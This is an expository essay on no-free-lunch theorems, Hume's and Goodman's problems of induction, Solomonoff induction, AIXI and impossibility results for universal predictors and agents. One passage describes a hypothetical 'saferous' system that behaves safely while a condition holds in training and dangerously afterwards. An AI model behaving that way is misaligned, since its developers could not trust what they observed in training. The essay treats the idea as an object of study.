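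When a set isn't closed, at least two algorithms differ on some measure of performance, but the difference may be tiny, and the proof doesn't show which algorithm is better. Igel and Toussaint therefore speak of a "free appetizer" instead of a free lunch. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that groups of algorithms differ in efficiency on restricted sets of small binary functions.

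The theorem can also hold when the weights are unequal. Igel and Toussaint proved that it holds if and only if functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. Suppose each box independently has a 10% chance of holding a coin. The eight cases are then far from equally likely, since all three boxes are empty 72.9% of the time and full 0.1% of the time. But a single coin is as likely to be in A as in B or C (8.1% each), and the same is true of a single empty box, so every order of search still does equally well. To show that the theorem does not apply to real problems, someone therefore has to show that some arrangements are likelier than their own shuffles, not just that the problems are not uniformly distributed.

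### Free lunches

Wolpert and Macready themselves found an exception in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005). They studied *self-play*, where programs play training games against each other to produce a champion, which then faces an outside opponent. They measured a champion by its result against the opponent's most damaging possible reply.

In their smallest example, the champion has two strategies, the opponent has two replies to each, and each pairing pays the champion either ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible games. Suppose the trainer has tried one reply to each strategy, and strategy 1 earned ½ while strategy 2 earned 1. Strategy 1 guarantees only ½, whatever its untested reply pays. Strategy 2 guarantees ½ or 1 depending on its untested reply, which averages ¾ over the games that fit the results. A trainer who picks strategy 2 therefore does better, on average over all games, than one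 who picks strategy 1.

Even the choice of training games affects the average guarantee. If the trainer can test two pairings and then picks the strategy with the better expected guarantee, testing both replies to one strategy gives an average guarantee of 23/32 over all 16 games, compared with 22/32 for testing one reply to each strategy. The original theorem doesn't cover this because it scores an algorithm only on values it has seen, whereas a champion's guarantee also depends on replies that nobody tried in training. Wolpert and Macready argue that the theorem still holds in ordinary biological coevolution, where there is no final champion.

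Continuous spaces are another exception to the theorems, though the details are in dispute. Auger and Teytaud concluded that no such theorem exists for continuous spaces. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) found that some exist, but only in a few extreme cases, such as when the function is constant. McDermott notes that Rowe and colleagues attributed Auger and Teytaud's result to how they framed the question. The dispute matters less for actual programs, since a computer stores even a "continuous" quantity with finitely many digits.

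Two algorithms with equal averages can still differ in how far each can fall behind the other. In the table of boxes, Bob beats Alice by two steps when the only coin is in C, but she never beats him by more than one. Wolpert and Macready call this a *head-to-head minimax distinction*. A searcher who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind a rival has a reason to prefer Bob's order, even with no idea where the coins are.

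### What Wolpert thinks the theorems mean

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform distribution over problems a tool for proving things about other distributions. He does not believe that all problems are equally likely. He cares most about a formula that applies to any distribution. In this formula, an algorithm's expected performance is its performance on each function multiplied by the probability of that function, summed over all functions. This sum is an inner product, a measure of how well two lists of numbers line up, so an algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the problems it meets.

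Suppose the owner of the boxes hides a single coin, in A 80% of the time and in B or C 10% of the time each. Alice needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 steps on average, while Bob needs 2, because her order fits the owner's habits better. Now suppose Alice has heard that the owner has a favourite box, but not which one. The problems still have structure, but she has no more reason to start with A than with C. Wolpert and Macready stress that the existence of structure does not justify choosing a particular algorithm unless the choice reflects what the structure is.

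Wolpert also averages over all possible distributions, and again no algorithm does better than any other. This adds less than it seems to, because his proof relies on the fact that averaging over all distributions gives every function the same weight, which leads back to the original theorem.

Wolpert's most striking example is *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A scientist holds back part of her data, trains each method on the rest, and chooses the one that best predicts the part she held back. Another scientist does the same but chooses the method that predicts it worst. By the learning theorem, the second does as well as the first on new cases, averaged over all possible functions. Wolpert concludes that people who use cross-validation are making some assumption about the world, and that nobody has managed to write it down. He does not recommend the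 second procedure, and he finds it hard to imagine any scientist who would prefer it. He speculates that a head-to-head difference between the two procedures might one day justify cross-validation.

McDermott accepts the mathematics but disputes the common inference among researchers that every algorithm must be tailored to a narrow field before it can do well. He argues that widely used general methods may already be specialised in the way that matters, because they suit problems in which good solutions tend to lie near other good ones. Such problems could include planning timetables, designing aircraft wings and choosing delivery routes. The theorems don't determine how wide the class of problems that suits one algorithm can be, so a solver could be specialised in Wolpert's sense and still be extremely general by ordinary standards.

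### Two common misreadings

The no-free-lunch theorems allow some methods to beat random search in practice, though many people think otherwise. Suppose a mountain path has 1,000 marked points, all at different heights, and climbs steadily to one summit before descending steadily. A halving method compares the heights at points 500 and 501. If point 501 is higher, the summit is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the summit in at most 20 queries, while random search needs 500.5 on average. The theorems don't contradict this, because the set of single-summit paths isn't closed under reordering of the heights. Averaged over every possible order of the 1,000 heights, the halving method would also need 500.5 queries, if it continued with untried points whenever it missed the summit.

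An algorithm can gain on some problems without anyone ever encountering the losses that offset the gain, though the theorems are also misread as ruling this out. The halving method must do worse than random search somewhere, but only about one in 10²²⁶⁷ of the possible orders has a single summit, so its gain of some 480 queries on those is offset across a vastly larger number of other orders. On average over the others, it is slower than random search by less than 10⁻²²⁶⁴ of a query, though it may be much slower on some of them and is faster on others. McDermott informally sorts functions into those with structure that helps a search algorithm, those with structure that misleads it, and those with no usable structure, which are by far the most numerous. On the last kind, an algorithm does about as well as random search.

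The compensating losses may therefore fall on problems that nobody has or wants to solve. The educational website AISafety.info makes this point in reply to people who think the theorems rule out general intelligence. Misleading problems are more of a concern when an opponent sets them. An opponent who knows that Alice always starts with A can put the only coin in C every time, so that she always needs three steps. If she chooses her order at random, she needs two steps on average, wherever the coin is.

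## Learning from experience and the preference for simple explanations

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that possible problems don't all count equally in the real world. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the world "massively structured" and say that the theorems contradict our experience because they don't account for this structure. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, describes two ways of weighting problems. In the first, every possible output of a problem is equally likely, so the theorems apply and general intelligence is impossible. In the second, programs generate the problems. The programs can't all be equally likely because there are infinitely many of them, and some agents can then be better than others in general.

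Almost everyone believes the real world is more like the second case, but explaining why a learner is justified in believing this is much harder.

### Hume's problem

The philosopher David Hume asked in the 18th century what justifies inferring the future from the past. The sun has risen every day so far, but logic doesn't guarantee that it will rise tomorrow, because a world in which it doesn't rise involves no contradiction. Appealing to the fact that nature has been regular until now would be circular, because concluding that it will stay regular is itself an inference from the past to the future.

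In *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, Schurz says that the no-free-lunch theorem can be seen as a mathematical proof of Hume's scepticism. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) think it corresponds only to the first half of Hume's argument. The theorems concern what a learner can prove by mathematics alone, and Hume needed a separate argument to show that experience can't justify induction either.

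Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to the equal-weight average itself. In their example, someone eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. If all sequences of good and bad mornings are equally likely, then even after 99 tasty bowls in a row, the next bowl still has a 50% chance of being tasty. They conclude, as earlier critics did, that using the average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

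Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that he assumes this, and repeats that the mere existence of structure does not favour any particular algorithm. He seems right, but if so, the theorems also give no reason to expect learning to fail.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't rely on an average. They argue that every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, just as every key in the table of keys and locks failed on some lock that another key could open.

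### Why experience can't supply the first assumption

A learner might hope to find out from experience which assumptions work. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland examine this idea using their function on the numbers 0 to 18. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, fits the three observations, but so does the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9.

There is a statistical argument for the simpler guess. There are 19 × 19 = 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀. Any two observations determine exactly one of them, so the third observation is a real test, which f(x) = x passes. There are 130,321 functions with powers up to x³, and this larger family can fit any three observations, so we should expect one of its members to fit these.

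However, the cubic also belongs to a small family, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. This family has 361 members too. As before, two observations pick out one member and the third confirms it. Ebtekar and colleagues built this family after seeing the data, but a learner who had started with it would have had exactly as much evidence for the cubic as other people have for f(x) = x. According to learning theory, small families are preferable because they are less likely to fit by accident, but the theory doesn't identify which small family contains the truth.

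This puzzle resembles one by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that any set of observations fits several patterns. Someone certain that past patterns would continue would still have to know which ones. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalise Goodman's riddle rather than Hume's argument. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety. They call an answer "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Suppose that developers train a system to give safe answers, and that the condition holds throughout training but not afterwards. The training examples fit "give safe answers" and "give saferous answers" equally well.

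Ebtekar and colleagues use a thought experiment to examine whether evolution may already have given people a preference for the right patterns. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Every day the environment presents one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 is left after three days. These survivors have a perfect record, but when a new number arrives on day four, only one in 19 of them survives, which is no better than chance.

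Suppose that 1% of the original creatures computed f(x) = x and the rest had random functions. After three days, the creatures computing f(x) = x make up about 98.6% of the survivors, and about 98.7% of those survivors get through day four. But if the environment had followed the cubic all along and the number on day four were 0, fewer than one in a thousand would survive. Selection amplifies whatever bias the population started with, and whether that helps depends on the environment.

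Real evolution probably didn't start from a uniform population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules in the primordial soup could arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which would make functions with simple circuits more common from the beginning. This could explain why living things favour simple patterns, but it doesn't show that simple patterns will keep working.

### Assumptions for one problem at a time

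Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who think that Hume asked for too much. According to Elliott Sober, Hume confused "every inductive inference needs some assumption" with "there is some assumption that every inductive inference needs". The difference is like that between "every key fails to open some lock" and "there is some lock that no key opens". If every inductive inference needs an assumption, but there is no single assumption that they all need, nobody has to prove that nature as a whole is uniform.

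Many standard learning algorithms fit this picture, because their inputs are the data and a *model*, which is a set of hypotheses the user considers possible. For example, an engineer may assume that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, and ask an algorithm for the line that best fits her measurements. Given her assumption, learning theory can show that choosing the best-fitting line is better than choosing the worst-fitting one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against its reverse in the same way. The theorems cover functions that go from data alone to a conclusion, so they don't rule out a justification that depends on the user's model.

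The engineer still has to defend her assumption about springs. She can cite earlier experiments, but these relied on their own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the regress has no obvious end. Their account describes ordinary science well, but it is less helpful for a machine that is supposed to handle any problem by itself, because such a machine would have to choose its own models.

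### Following the best forecasters

Schurz has a different answer to Hume, which he calls *meta-induction*. A learner who can't prove that any method will succeed can still track how well the available methods predict and give more weight to those with better records.

The mathematics is simplest with *log loss*, under which a forecaster loses log₂(1/p) bits when something happens to which she gave probability p. She loses nothing if she was certain, 1 bit if she gave it 50%, and 2 bits if she gave it 25%. Suppose a learner starts by trusting two forecasters equally, then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards whichever predicts better. The probability he gives to a whole sequence of events is then the average of the two forecasters' probabilities for it. This average is at least half the better forecaster's probability, so his total loss exceeds hers by at most 1 bit, however long the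 sequence. With 1,024 forecasters, his loss exceeds the best one's by at most 10 bits. The proof needs no assumptions about the world, so these limits hold even if an enemy chooses the events.

Wolpert accepts results of this kind but denies that they solve Hume's problem. The guarantee compares the learner with particular rivals on the same sequence, and no-free-lunch theorems allow one method to have an advantage over another in such comparisons. Averaged over all sequences, the learner's yes-or-no predictions are still right only half the time. Wolpert also shows that any such method does worse than random guessing under some distributions over problems, while a method that makes the opposite predictions does better. He doubts the guarantee matters much in practice, because scientists consider only a few theories at once and seldom switch between them.

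Wolpert also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that makes every frequency equally likely. Over three mornings of oatmeal, that prior gives zero, one, two and three tasty bowls a 25% chance each. After two tasty bowls, the chance of a third is 75%, compared with 50% if all eight sequences are equally likely. Wolpert objects that statistical physics has had great success giving equal weight to each detailed pattern. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction isn't tied to any particular prior. The guarantee for the two forecasters supports his reply, since it holds for each sequence separately. But it ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best forecaster he listens to, and all of them may be bad.

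### Solomonoff induction

The more forecasters a learner listens to, the less likely it is that all of them are bad. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of information in individual strings, proposed a method that in effect listens to every possible computer program. It works as follows:

1. Take all programs that print a sequence of 0s and 1s.
2. Give each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of typing it by flipping a coin n times.
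3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Predict the next symbol by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 0 next and those that print a 1.

In symbols, the probability of a sequence x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next symbol is a, given x, is P(xa)/P(x). *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introduction to the field, traces the method to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the data, and Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest.

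Suppose that only three programs exist. The first prints 0 forever and is 5 bits long. The second prints 01 over and over and is 8 bits long. The third prints 01 three times and then 1 forever, and is 14 bits long. Their weights are in the ratio 512 : 64 : 1. If the first symbol is 0, all three remain, and the method gives another 0 a probability of 512/577, or about 89%. If the next symbol is 1, the first program is ruled out. After 010101, the other two programs predict different symbols for the first time, and the method gives 0 a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. The longer program keeps a nonzero probability unless the data contradict it.

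The guarantee for forecasters also applies to this method. If an n-bit program generates the data, the method's total log loss never exceeds n bits, even over an infinite sequence. Each time the method assigns the true next symbol a probability below 50%, it adds more than 1 bit to that total, so this can happen at most n times. The learner doesn't need to know which program generates the data or what kind of pattern to look for.

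No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of P(x) can only rise towards the true value. But Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall, and the computer cannot determine how close it is to the correct prediction. No other program can offer the same guarantee as the exact method either, because for every predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict.

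### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In most languages f(x) = x is shorter than the cubic, but someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the cubic and f(x) = x takes a page. Solomonoff's method would then favour the cubic.

Defenders of the method point out that any general-purpose language can imitate any other through an interpreter, a program that translates between them. The length of the shortest program for a sequence therefore differs between two languages by at most a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible relative to the total length as the sequence grows. But Sterkenburg notes that for a given sequence of a million symbols, there is no limit to how much the choice of language can matter, since the interpreter may be far longer than the data.

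Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity is what makes the method work. The proof of the guarantee requires every program to have some weight, but doesn't require short programs to have more. Because the weights of infinitely many programs must add up to at most 1, very long programs must get tiny weights under any scheme, but a learner can still rank any finite number of programs in any order. Solomonoff induction therefore can't justify Occam's razor in the cases people usually argue about, which involve choosing between a few theories on limited evidence. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that in machines less powerful than a general-purpose computer, some simple patterns rarely occur, which weakens the case for preferring simple explanations of the physical world.

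### Information vantage points

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute measure of simplicity. Following Schurz, they ask which methods are *accessible* to a learner, measured by how much she has to add to the information she already has. Someone can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it all out, by sending a compressed file to a reader who can unpack it, or by giving a one-line download command to a reader with internet access. For a reader who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. A learner's *information vantage point* is all the information she has.

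More information doesn't always make things easier to find. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book, and directions to any book would be about as long as the book itself.

Ebtekar and colleagues then modify Solomonoff induction so that every program can read everything in the vantage point. A program that downloads a library of statistical software and runs it now counts as short. Their main theorem compares this modified method, M, with any rival predictor R on any data x:

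L(M, x) − L(R, x) ≤ I(R : x) + c.

Here L is total log loss, c is a constant that depends only on the reference computer, and I(R : x) is the number of bits M would save in predicting x if it were given R's code. The main step of the proof is that if M had R's code, some short program inside M would run R, so M's loss would be at most a constant above R's. Any larger gap must therefore come from M not having the code.

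For example, suppose that 100 football matches are pure toss-ups as far as anyone can tell today. M will lose about 100 bits predicting them. A rival whose code happens to contain all 100 results loses nothing, but its advantage over M is exactly the 100 bits of results already in its code. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can be expected to create such information, even with random numbers. Someone who guesses the results by flipping coins has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting them all right.

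So if all physical processes are computable, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume at this point, no engineer can deliberately build a predictor that does much better than M from the same vantage point. This is a much stronger claim to universality than the no-free-lunch debate might suggest, but it has limits. M may take unlimited time. The theorem also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If M has to guess 0 or 1 each time, an opponent can choose a sequence that makes every guess wrong. At least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, though neither contains any information about it.

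The theorem doesn't guarantee that M will predict well either. If the world followed the cubic, M would predict wrongly at first from most people's vantage points, and so would any predictor those people could build. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure the world has any structure. They replace Hume's question with one they can answer, which is whether a learner could have done better with what she had.

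### What an approximation is worth

Since nobody can run Solomonoff induction, its supporters often treat it as a gold standard for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg considers the advice to approximate it almost empty, because for any prediction program, one can choose a reference language and a time limit that make the program count as an approximation. Arguing for one language over another also looks to him like arguing for a particular inductive bias, which the universal method was supposed to avoid.

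Sterkenburg reports a related dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth described in 2023. Supporters answer the charge that the method is incomputable by proposing a computable approximation. To the charge that it depends on the language, they reply that two versions with different languages will come to agree in the long run if a computable process generates the data. But two computable approximations may never come to agree, so supporters can't use both answers together.

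Approximations keep part of the guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that runs all programs in parallel and gives less computing time to longer ones. It competes with every predictor that is both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with the predictor's length. Competing with a 20-bit predictor means running about a million times slower, and competing with a 100-bit predictor means running about 10³⁰ times slower. The vantage point helps because it can turn a long program into a short reference to existing code. But choosing what to put there still means choosing a bias, as Sterkenburg would expect.

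### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, learn by adjusting many numbers called parameters. Theorems show that a big enough network can approximate almost any function. Ebtekar and colleagues note that histograms can too, so this ability doesn't explain why networks learn well, though it is sometimes given as the reason. How well a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning which functions it favors among those that fit the data.

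In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that this bias explains how networks do well despite the no-free-lunch theorems. They said that real data and neural networks both tend towards low complexity, so a single type of model can do well in many fields. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this but ask what the complexity is measured relative to. They add that past success on real data alone can't justify the bias, for the same reason that the creatures' perfect record was not evidence about day four.

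In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied the bias toward simple functions in networks before training. According to Sterkenburg, they set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Each function turned a list of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, and different ways of drawing the random parameters made little difference. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured with a standard data-compression algorithm.

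Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees little reason to connect it with Solomonoff. The result shows that certain networks have the same biases as certain compression algorithms, and researchers still have to learn which kinds of data suit those biases. That seems fair, although a bias that suits most data people care about would be an important finding even if it were unrelated to universal induction.

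Ebtekar and colleagues review later work on the cause. In 2024, Buzaglo and colleagues proved that in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings. A random search for settings that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these simpler functions. In 2026, Arthur Jacot linked a measure of parameter size in one common type of network to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, though it isn't clear that ordinary training keeps this measure small.

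Other researchers have tried to teach the bias directly. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of randomly generated programs, so that it would learn to approximate Solomonoff induction without seeing any real data. In 2026 Cowsik and colleagues extended this by letting the program generator evolve along with the network. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even these training data do not determine how the network behaves on new inputs. Since the networks did well on new inputs, part of the explanation must be a bias they had before training. Nobody has shown whether that bias favours short programs in general or only small circuits.

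## Problems that defeat one particular solver

No inductive bias makes a solver right about everything, though a good one can make it right far more often than chance. The proof takes one solver at a time and constructs a problem that this solver fails, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems average over problems.

### Doing the opposite of the prediction

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to write down exact rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be aiming for a "universal learning machine" and offered a proof that none is possible.

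Suppose a program sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess each bit before it appears. Anyone with a copy of the program can construct a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far.
2. Make the next bit the opposite of its guess.
3. Return to step 1.

The predictor is wrong every time. Learning from its mistakes doesn't help, because the copy learns in the same way. Yet the sequence is computable, since these three steps are a program.

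For example, take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been commoner so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Count of 0s and 1s | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

The counts are equal after every second bit, so the pattern repeats and the defeating sequence is 101010... A trivial predictor that guesses 1 first and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit predicts this sequence perfectly.

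Combining the two predictors does not remove the problem, because the combination is also a program and so has its own defeating sequence. Suppose it follows whichever predictor has made fewer mistakes so far, and the majority predictor if they are tied. It makes only one mistake on 101010..., but its defeating sequence is 11000111000111..., which consists of runs of three after the first two bits. Adding a third predictor that expects runs of three would produce a larger combination, which would again have a defeating sequence.

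A predictor can make fewer errors by guessing at random against a sequence built to defeat it. But in 2006 the computer scientist Shane Legg pointed out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that each bit of the sequence can then be whichever one the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor will be right about half the time at best.

Sterkenburg argues that a more general version of Putnam's argument also defeats Solomonoff induction, even though no program can carry out Solomonoff induction and therefore none can compute the opposite of its predictions.

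### Longer predictors and missing proofs

Legg also asks how complex a predictor must be to do well on many sequences. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest program and says a predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must itself be at least n bits long, give or take a constant. Suppose the instructions for running a predictor and reversing its guesses take 50 bits. Adding them to a 1,000-bit predictor makes a 1,050-bit program, which generates a sequence that the predictor always guesses wrong. So no 1,000-bit predictor can learn every sequence with a program of up to 1,050 bits. Some very short predictors can still learn very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits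 and then continues with 0s forever.

Predictors only slightly longer than this do exist. Legg describes one that has built into it the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many of them have printed one more bit than it has seen, then takes its prediction from one whose output matches the data. Eventually only the right program matches. But no general procedure can compute the built-in number.

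Mathematicians can't certify such predictors beyond a certain point either. Legg proved that every consistent formal system has a limit on n above which it can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences with programs of up to n bits. If such proofs existed for every n, a short program could search through the system's proofs, stop at the first one for a given n, and print the predictor it describes. The program would only need to contain the system's rules and the number n, so it would be a short description of the predictor. For large n this is impossible, because a predictor that general has no short description. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This seems right for complete guarantees, though the theorem doesn't rule out proving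 more limited results about a predictor or building a good one without a proof.

Another of Legg's results makes the limits on length look less serious. One fixed, short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. It tries all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. The sequences that require long predictors are therefore so slow to generate that nobody would ever see much of one. But the short predictor is also very slow, and after only 30 bits it may need about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ steps for its next guess. Putnam's argument applies again to predictors that have to be fast, because reversing a guess takes almost no time, so the sequence that defeats them can be generated nearly as fast as they guess.

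### A score over all environments

An agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, so Legg's results apply to agents too. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a single measure of how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward.

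The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with a 3-bit description and chess with a 10-bit description, weighted 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that always wins but earns nothing in the guessing game would score about 0.001. A simple learner that earns half the possible reward in the guessing game and loses every chess game would score 0.0625. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward.

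The ranking depends on the weights, and not everyone accepts them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight the environments.

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI keeps every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because no algorithm can compute K in general. Hutter and others have used it as a theoretical ideal, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI" at the endpoint of machine intelligence.

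Even AIXI loses to worse agents in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?" At first, the player gets each note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be saying yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the more intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

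### Two doors

A simpler example involves no misleading evidence. An agent must go through one of two identical doors and cannot come back. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to a reward of 0 at every step. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1.

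| Policy | Left door is good | Right door is good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Go left with probability p | p | 1 − p | 1 |

The best possible score in each world is 1, so an agent that was best in both would have scores that add up to 2. Every policy's scores add up to exactly 1, so no agent can be best in both.

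Unlike Putnam's argument, the two-door problem doesn't require a program that can reproduce the solver's guesses, and it doesn't have to be adapted to the agent. It defeats AIXI and any other agent, however much computing power the agent has, because the agent can't get the information it needs before it chooses. If the agent could come back, it could try both doors and lose only a few steps of reward.

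### Doing as well as possible in the end

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use a more forgiving standard, which does not penalize an agent for choices it made before it could learn anything. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best available from its current position shrinks to zero over time. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap shrinks to zero, so it can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

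An agent that has gone through the bad door meets both standards, because nothing better is now available to it. Lattimore and Hutter recognise this as a weakness of the definition, but they prove that no computable agent can meet even the weak standard in every computable environment. Their proof is Putnam's argument with actions in place of guesses. The agent has two buttons, and the environment runs a copy of the agent to predict which one it will press, then gives a reward of 1 only for pressing the other. The agent never receives a reward, although 1 was available at every step.

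They also show that the strong standard is impossible for agents that don't act at random, even agents that no computer could run. In one environment, "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0. After some point, an agent that meets the standard there never presses "down" ten times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, after that point, pressing "down" ten times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it acts the same way and never finds the better reward.

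Random exploration changes this result. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, if it only looks a limited distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. It explores less often over time but never stops for good, so it always has some chance of finding a hidden reward. No computer can run Inq over all computable environments, but the same approach is practical for narrower classes.

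Narrower classes of environments also allow other guarantees. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) show in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that agents which act on optimistic assumptions become optimal in any finite class of environments, whereas agents like AIXI sometimes don't.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

An agent that never stops exploring is in danger if some actions can destroy it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They count losing this ability as incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose it without losing most of its other abilities too. The theorem assumes that the environment offers no way to get nearly perfect rewards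 forever, but the conclusion holds for all existing agents of this kind even without that assumption.

The main step in the proof is showing that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after 50 attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives perfect rewards forever after the 51st attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't give up. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

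As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

AIXI can avoid this because it weighs the likely benefit of exploring against the likely loss. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which one button always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance to the second button never giving a reward. Trying it once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should try it. But if it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward falls to about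 1%, and the agent should never try it again. The agent may miss a large reward, which is why AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, but this seems a reasonable trade-off for not having to try everything.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn enough from exploring, it is likely to let the mentor choose the next actions. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and the agent is only as safe as its mentor, but it doesn't have to try every dangerous action itself to learn what happens.

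### A prior that experience can't correct

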